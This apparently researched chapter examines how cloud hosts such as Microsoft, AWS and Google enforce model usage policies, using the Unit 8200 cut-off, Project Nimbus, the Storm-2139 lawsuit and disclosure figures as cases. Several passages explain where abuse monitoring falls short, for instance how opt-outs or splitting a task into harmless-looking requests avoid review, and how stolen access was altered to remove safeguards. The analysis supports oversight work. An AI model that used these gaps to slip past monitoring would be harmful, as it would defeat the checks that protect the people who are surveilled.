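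An anonymous Israeli security official told the AP that the cut-off did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. The official had reason to play down the loss, but the claim is plausible because seven weeks passed between the Guardian's report and Microsoft's decision, which gave the unit time to copy its files. Microsoft could reasonably answer that no vendor can stop a customer from buying elsewhere, and that its aim was to stop its own services from supporting the surveillance. The cut-off may have achieved that aim, but it probably did little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

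The more damaging criticism is that Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists. The digital rights group EFF called it "willful blindness" to wait for definitive proof when the risks are this clear. Microsoft replied that it respects customers' privacy. That is a good reason not to read their files, and few companies would use a cloud host that read them. But it doesn't explain why headquarters seems to have known less about the project than the company's engineers did.

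Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University raised a different concern after the first review, comparing Microsoft to a tank manufacturer that tells a country at war how it may use the tanks. Smith answered that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to sell. Unlike a tank manufacturer, which can't take back a tank it has sold, Microsoft can stop providing storage on any day of the contract.

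### The departures at Microsoft Israel

Microsoft continued to investigate its Israeli subsidiary in 2026. In May, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the subsidiary's general manager, was leaving after an investigation into its work with the ministry. Several managers in its governance department had also left. A team from headquarters had travelled to Israel to examine, among other things, whether local managers had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to Globes, the investigation also covered military units other than Unit 8200, and Microsoft put Microsoft France in temporary control of the subsidiary.

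Microsoft confirmed that Haimovich was leaving but declined to comment on the reasons, so the link between the departure and the investigation rests on unnamed sources. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the first review found nothing wrong partly because the best-informed employees had disclosed the least. If so, interviewing dozens of employees gave the company false reassurance, because the review depended on the people whose work it was supposed to check.

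On June 4, Microsoft announced that the outside inquiry was complete and that its factual findings had not changed. The summary does not mention the departures. In it, Microsoft promises better checks before national security contracts, regular reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, more guidance for employees, and a channel called Trusted Technology Review where they can raise concerns anonymously.

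*Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes another measure, a change in how Microsoft oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This may be the most important of the measures, since an engineer with an Israeli clearance may know why the army wants more storage but be forbidden to tell anyone in the United States. An anonymous reporting channel doesn't help that engineer if making the report is a crime. Microsoft says it will keep obeying clearance laws, so it may have to decline some projects because its headquarters isn't allowed to know what they are for.

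Globes and IHRB both report that Microsoft also worried about its legal exposure in Europe because the military had used European servers. That exposure continued in December 2026, when two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the complaint relies on a whistleblower's records, which allegedly show Dutch servers handling monitoring, security and authentication for the app. Those are ordinary services too, so Microsoft would again have to look at what they support to decide whether its principle applies.

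### Project Nimbus

Microsoft was free to suspend the unit because it had sold to the ministry on its standard terms. Amazon and Google may not be free to do the same. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. In October 2025 the three news organisations behind the Unit 8200 investigation reported on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. According to +972's article, republished by The Wire, the contract prohibits the two companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service.

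Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025) adds that a company would reportedly face financial and legal penalties for pulling out. The same documents describe a signalling scheme in which a company that had secretly given Israeli data to a foreign authority would identify the country to Israel through the amount of a payment. For the United States, whose dialling code is 1, the payment would be 1,000 shekels.

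Google called the accusations false and said that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract", but the reporters say the leaked documents include a finalised version of the contract. Google also said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. This doesn't settle whether it can suspend the government's access. A contract could include Google's list of forbidden uses and still bar Google from cutting off a customer that ignores it, which would remove Google's most effective means of enforcing the policy.

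In a statement to Android Authority about requests for customer data, Amazon denied having any process for getting around its confidentiality obligations, but it did not say whether AWS could suspend the Israeli government. Google has also said that Nimbus is not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads". EFF contrasts this with reports that the government may use any service in Google's cloud catalogue for any purpose, and says Google has declined to explain the difference.

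Microsoft also bid for Nimbus. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, citing the Guardian, reports that Microsoft lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms. If the reported ban on suspending service was one of those terms, losing the contract in 2021 left Microsoft able to cut off the unit in 2025. Globes reports that Israeli defence units have since moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale, mostly with simple applications such as desktop software.

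## How cloud companies enforce the rules of the models they host

Microsoft was enforcing its own rules when it cut off the Israeli unit, but a cloud host that sells another developer's model also has to deal with that developer's rules. Amazon, for example, sells Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service, and the job of reading customers' text moved from one company to the other within a few months of 2026.

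### Three policies for one customer

The software firm that buys Claude through Bedrock and sells call centres a transcript sorter has to follow three lists of restrictions. AWS's acceptable use policy, dated July 2021, covers every AWS service and has six items, including illegal activity, violating the rights of others, and spam. AWS's responsible AI policy of January 2025 adds seven prohibitions for AI services, including third-party models. The third list is Anthropic's usage policy. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* makes compliance with the cloud company's policies a condition of using Claude there.

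The lists cover some of the same subjects but set different limits.

| Subject | AWS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people | Forbidden if it violates privacy rights, for example if it is unlawful | Forbidden without consent, with some exemptions |
| Decisions about jobs, credit or health | Allowed with "appropriate human oversight" and testing | Allowed with a qualified reviewer and disclosure |
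| Weapons | AI may not perform a lethal function without human authorisation or control | Developing weapons is forbidden |

An intelligence agency with legal authority to analyse its recordings might satisfy AWS's rule on tracking but break Anthropic's. The agency has agreed to both, so the stricter rule applies, and AWS has to enforce a distinction that its own policy doesn't make.

A customer who runs Qwen on Bedrock has to follow AWS's two policies even if the model's licence is Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what the model is used for. A host can therefore restrict how a model is used even when its developer doesn't, but only for customers who rent the model instead of downloading it.

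AWS has the right to ask customers about their use. Customers must also submit a one-time usage form before first using Anthropic's models, according to *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). A company that submits the form from its main account unlocks the models for all the accounts in its organisation. A bank with 80 accounts could therefore submit a single form, which is unlikely to describe what each account will do with Claude next year.

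AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that automated systems may look for violations of AWS's terms or the model developer's. If they find a possible violation, AWS may email the account holder with questions. It may suspend access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply. Anthropic may also suspend a customer under the Bedrock terms for Claude.

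Anthropic has less information to act on, since AWS doesn't share the content of requests with developers. Anthropic might learn that the software firm's traffic has grown tenfold, but not that the new transcripts come from intercepted calls. In June 2026 AWS added a clause that, according to ConductAtlas's summary, lets it share with Anthropic the metadata in requests from products such as Claude Code. The purpose is to identify which Anthropic products people use, so the metadata probably reveals little about what they use them for.

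### Who reads the text on Bedrock

For a short time, AWS sent customers' text to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to accept a setting that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock. Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days, with human review. For every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed within AWS.

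The arrangement let Anthropic enforce its own policy directly, but some large customers disliked it. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic could keep text for up to two years if its classifiers flagged it as a violation.

AWS's service terms of August 20 required consent to send content to Anthropic for certain models, but the terms of September 1 did not, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas. AWS now carries out the human review that Anthropic requires. The old sharing setting still exists, but AWS describes it as a legacy option that no longer shares anything with a developer.

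Amazon Bedrock now blocks requests to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 unless the customer has agreed to review by AWS. AWS stores traffic to these models and runs automated classifiers on it, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.2 come under the same usage policy, but only Fable 5.2 leaves a record to review, of up to 30 days of text. Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies the extra retention by the newer models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, and because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. This makes more sense for hacking, where an older model may be much less dangerous, than for surveillance. An agency that wants to label phone calls by topic doesn't need the best model available, so it can use Opus 4.8 and avoid the review.

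It isn't clear how fully AWS's review process operates. In its October guide to verified access for security work, Anthropic wrote that Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags, but AWS writes in its own documents that it may conduct such reviews. Anthropic may have meant review by its own staff, or AWS may have announced the process before it was complete.

AWS also sells Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS, where AWS handles the invoices but Anthropic processes the text outside AWS. If the software firm bought Claude this way, it would still pay through AWS, but Anthropic rather than AWS would check its transcripts.

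### Monitoring on Microsoft's and Google's clouds

Microsoft's cloud has the same split. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and states that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. For Claude in Microsoft Foundry, the customer accepts Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic, not Microsoft, processes the data. If an agency uses a model on Azure to track people, the company in a position to notice is Microsoft for GPT and Anthropic for Claude, although Microsoft's code of conduct now applies to both.

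Microsoft has described its monitoring of OpenAI's models in more detail than AWS has for Bedrock. Classifiers first score prompts and answers for harmful content. Another part of the system then analyses the customer's behaviour over time, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the customer keeps trying to get round the model's safeguards. If the pattern suggests abuse, Microsoft may take a sample of the flagged text for a second review.

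Microsoft usually uses an AI model for the second review, without storing the text. If the model's confidence is too low, an authorised employee may read the sample. Microsoft emails the customer when it confirms abuse, and normally allows them to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend or end the customer's access if they do neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening.

Google's documentation for its own Gemini models described a similar process in 2025. If classifiers detected suspicious activity, Google could log the prompts, and authorised employees could read them and contact the customer. Google generally did not log prompts from large customers with invoiced accounts, and other customers could ask for an exception. Anthropic applies its own retention rules to the newest Claude models on every platform, including Google's cloud.

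| Model and host | Who handles the text | What the company keeps for monitoring | Who can avoid storage or human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | AWS | Nothing | Everyone |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Eligible companies, for now |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Eligible customers who ask |
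| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Text selected for possible human review | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in Foundry | Anthropic | All traffic, for at least 30 days | Eligible companies, for now |

### What opting out does to a restriction on use

Any Azure customer can adjust how sensitive the content filters are, but needs Microsoft's approval to switch them off or to change the abuse monitoring. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. Once it approves a change to the monitoring, it no longer stores prompts for human review. Automated checks may continue while the model is answering. If they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

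Anthropic is introducing a different kind of exemption, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, companies will be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud, hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. Eligible companies can use the Fable models without retention until the system is ready for them. AWS set December 31, 2026 as the end of that period in an October copy of its rules. Anthropic still applies its usage policy and real-time classifiers to these companies.

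A capability-level restriction remains largely enforceable when a customer opts out. If someone asks for ransomware, a classifier can detect the problem from that request alone and block it without storing anything. But the host loses the chance to notice later that 50 harmless-looking requests added up to one attack.

When a customer opts out of human review, restrictions on use cases become harder to enforce than restrictions on content. An agency with an exemption might send 10,000 transcripts and ask for a topic label for each. No single request would contain hate speech, malware or anything else a classifier would block. A person who read several hundred of them together might notice that the same 40 people appear repeatedly and that none of them is calling a company. That would be a good reason to question the agency, but after the opt-out nobody at the host can read the transcripts.

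However, the agency might have escaped notice even without an exemption. Under the standard arrangements on both Azure and Bedrock, employees read text only after an automated system has flagged it, and ordinary phone calls contain little that the system would flag. Filters can also flag legitimate work. AWS gives the examples of police analysts reviewing threats and healthcare providers processing notes from crisis interventions, and acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from a legitimate need.

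In return for an exemption, the host gets a chance to check the customer during the approval process. That is a reasonable exchange for a hospital with a legal duty to protect its patients' records. But an intelligence agency has equally good reasons to keep its text secret, and its purpose is harder to check. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. After approval, the host depends largely on the customer's account of its purpose, or on outsiders such as the journalists who reported on the Israeli unit.

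### Why one filter can't serve every policy

A company that hosts models from many developers also has to apply many different policies. Klyman measured how much the policies of 2024 had in common by comparing them across the survey's 127 categories. The agreement rate between two developers is the share of categories that both forbid or that neither forbids.

Here is the calculation for two imaginary developers and five categories.

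| Category | Developer A | Developer B | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Forbids | Forbids | Yes |
| Weapons | Forbids | Forbids | Yes |
| Political campaigning | Forbids | Doesn't mention | No |
| Medical advice | Doesn't mention | Forbids | No |
| Plagiarism | Doesn't mention | Doesn't mention | Yes |

They agree on three categories out of five, or 60%, although one of the three is a subject that neither policy mentions.

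Anthropic's policy agreed on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories with the policy of each of six other developers whose models AWS offered: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI. It therefore differed from each of them on at least 51 categories. Anthropic had 69 restrictions and Meta had 44, so at that level of agreement they shared at most 31. At least 38 of Anthropic's restrictions were missing from Meta's policy, and at least 13 of Meta's were missing from Anthropic's.

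A rate near 60% overstates how much the restrictions overlap, because the measure counts two policies as agreeing on a category when neither mentions it. A developer with no restrictions would have agreed with Anthropic on the 58 categories, or 46%, that Anthropic didn't mention. Reka, the Technology Innovation Institute and Together had very similar policies by this measure because all three had short lists.

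Klyman's requirement of near-identical wording probably makes the companies' rules look more different than they are in practice. A ban on "harassment" and a ban on "bullying" could count as different even though one filter would catch most breaches of both. But the rules would still differ under a looser standard, for example on political campaigning, which Anthropic banned at the time and Meta did not.

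If AWS used one filter to block everything that any developer forbids, it would also block uses that other developers allow. In the example, Developer B's customers would lose political campaigning and Developer A's would lose medical advice. A filter that blocked only what every developer forbids would stop spam and weapons but leave the restrictions on political campaigning and medical advice unenforced.

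The remaining option is for hosts to build a separate filter for each developer. In 2024, Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built such systems and doubted that they had the expertise to enforce policies stricter than their own. AWS now varies its storage and review by model, which is some progress, but it doesn't specify in its public description which of a developer's restrictions its automated checks cover.

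Separate filters would still miss violations of any restriction that depends on facts outside the text, such as Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers. AWS may be better placed than Anthropic to check who owns a customer, because AWS does the billing.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft has taken its strongest action against people who had no right to use its service. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen access to Azure OpenAI, altered what the service could do, and resold it with instructions for making forbidden content. The output included nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

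Microsoft's claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and federal racketeering law. Microsoft also said the activity broke its acceptable use policy and code of conduct, but it didn't need to rely on them. A claim for unauthorised access can succeed against someone who never accepted Microsoft's terms, and it doesn't depend on whether a court would uphold a particular usage restriction.

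The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft said it had also identified two members in the United States, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

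Microsoft divided the group into people who created the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them to make images. The seizure targeted the supply of tools, which would have remained in place if Microsoft had blocked a single user. Microsoft reported that some members began blaming one another after the court unsealed the case, and that it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

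Those results disrupted the operation, but they did not come from a trial in which the defendants answered the allegations. They are still better evidence that enforcement had an effect than a list of closed accounts would be. The resellers were using access that belonged to legitimate customers, so closing those customers' accounts would have punished the victims and left the resellers free to use someone else's.

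The case is little guide to how a host would treat a paying customer that breaks a usage restriction, because Storm-2139 had no contract to lose and nobody could argue that its access was authorised. A court would find it much harder to decide whether an agency's transcript labels amounted to surveillance.

### What companies disclose about enforcement

There is little public information about enforcement, and companies have become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added new companies, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

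| Company | Overall score out of 100, 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

These scores measure transparency as a whole, including on subjects such as training data and energy use as well as usage policies, so Anthropic's lead over Amazon doesn't show that it enforces its restrictions better. A company can also be open about weak enforcement. According to the index, companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and the effects of that use, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether a restriction works.

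The index is even less informative about cloud hosts. It scores Amazon as the developer of its own models, not as the company that applies Anthropic's policy on Bedrock, and Microsoft is not among the 13 companies it scores. It also doesn't report how often AWS has suspended customers for breaking Anthropic's rules.

Google earlier said it had taken no action under its generative AI policy, a rare case of a company giving a definite figure. That statement is now out of date, and it was hard to interpret even when Google made it. Google may have found no violations, done little to look for them, or acted against users under a different policy, such as its general cloud terms. The figure of zero means little without the number of customers Google had investigated.

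Developers' threat reports contain more detail, but they describe cases the companies chose to publish. OpenAI's total of more than 40 disrupted networks, for example, doesn't show what share of misuse went undetected or whether the people behind the networks stopped. Anthropic's distillation complaint covers 24,000 accounts but only three alleged operators.

Counts of banned accounts are particularly easy to misread. If a reseller keeps 20,000 accounts open by replacing each one a vendor closes, the vendor could ban 1,000 accounts a week and report 52,000 bans in a year. The reseller would still have 20,000 accounts, and its customers might not have noticed any interruption. A rising number of bans could result from better detection, more misuse or faster replacement.

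To show that a use stopped on its own service, a vendor would need to follow the operator after the ban and look for the same activity under other names. Even that wouldn't reveal a move to another vendor. The Israeli unit seems to have prepared such a move before Microsoft acted.

Cloud hosts could fill part of this gap, because they can see customers move between models. AWS could report, for each model developer, how many customers it questioned, how many it suspended, and how many of the suspended customers later tried another model on Bedrock. Neither AWS nor Microsoft appears to publish such figures.
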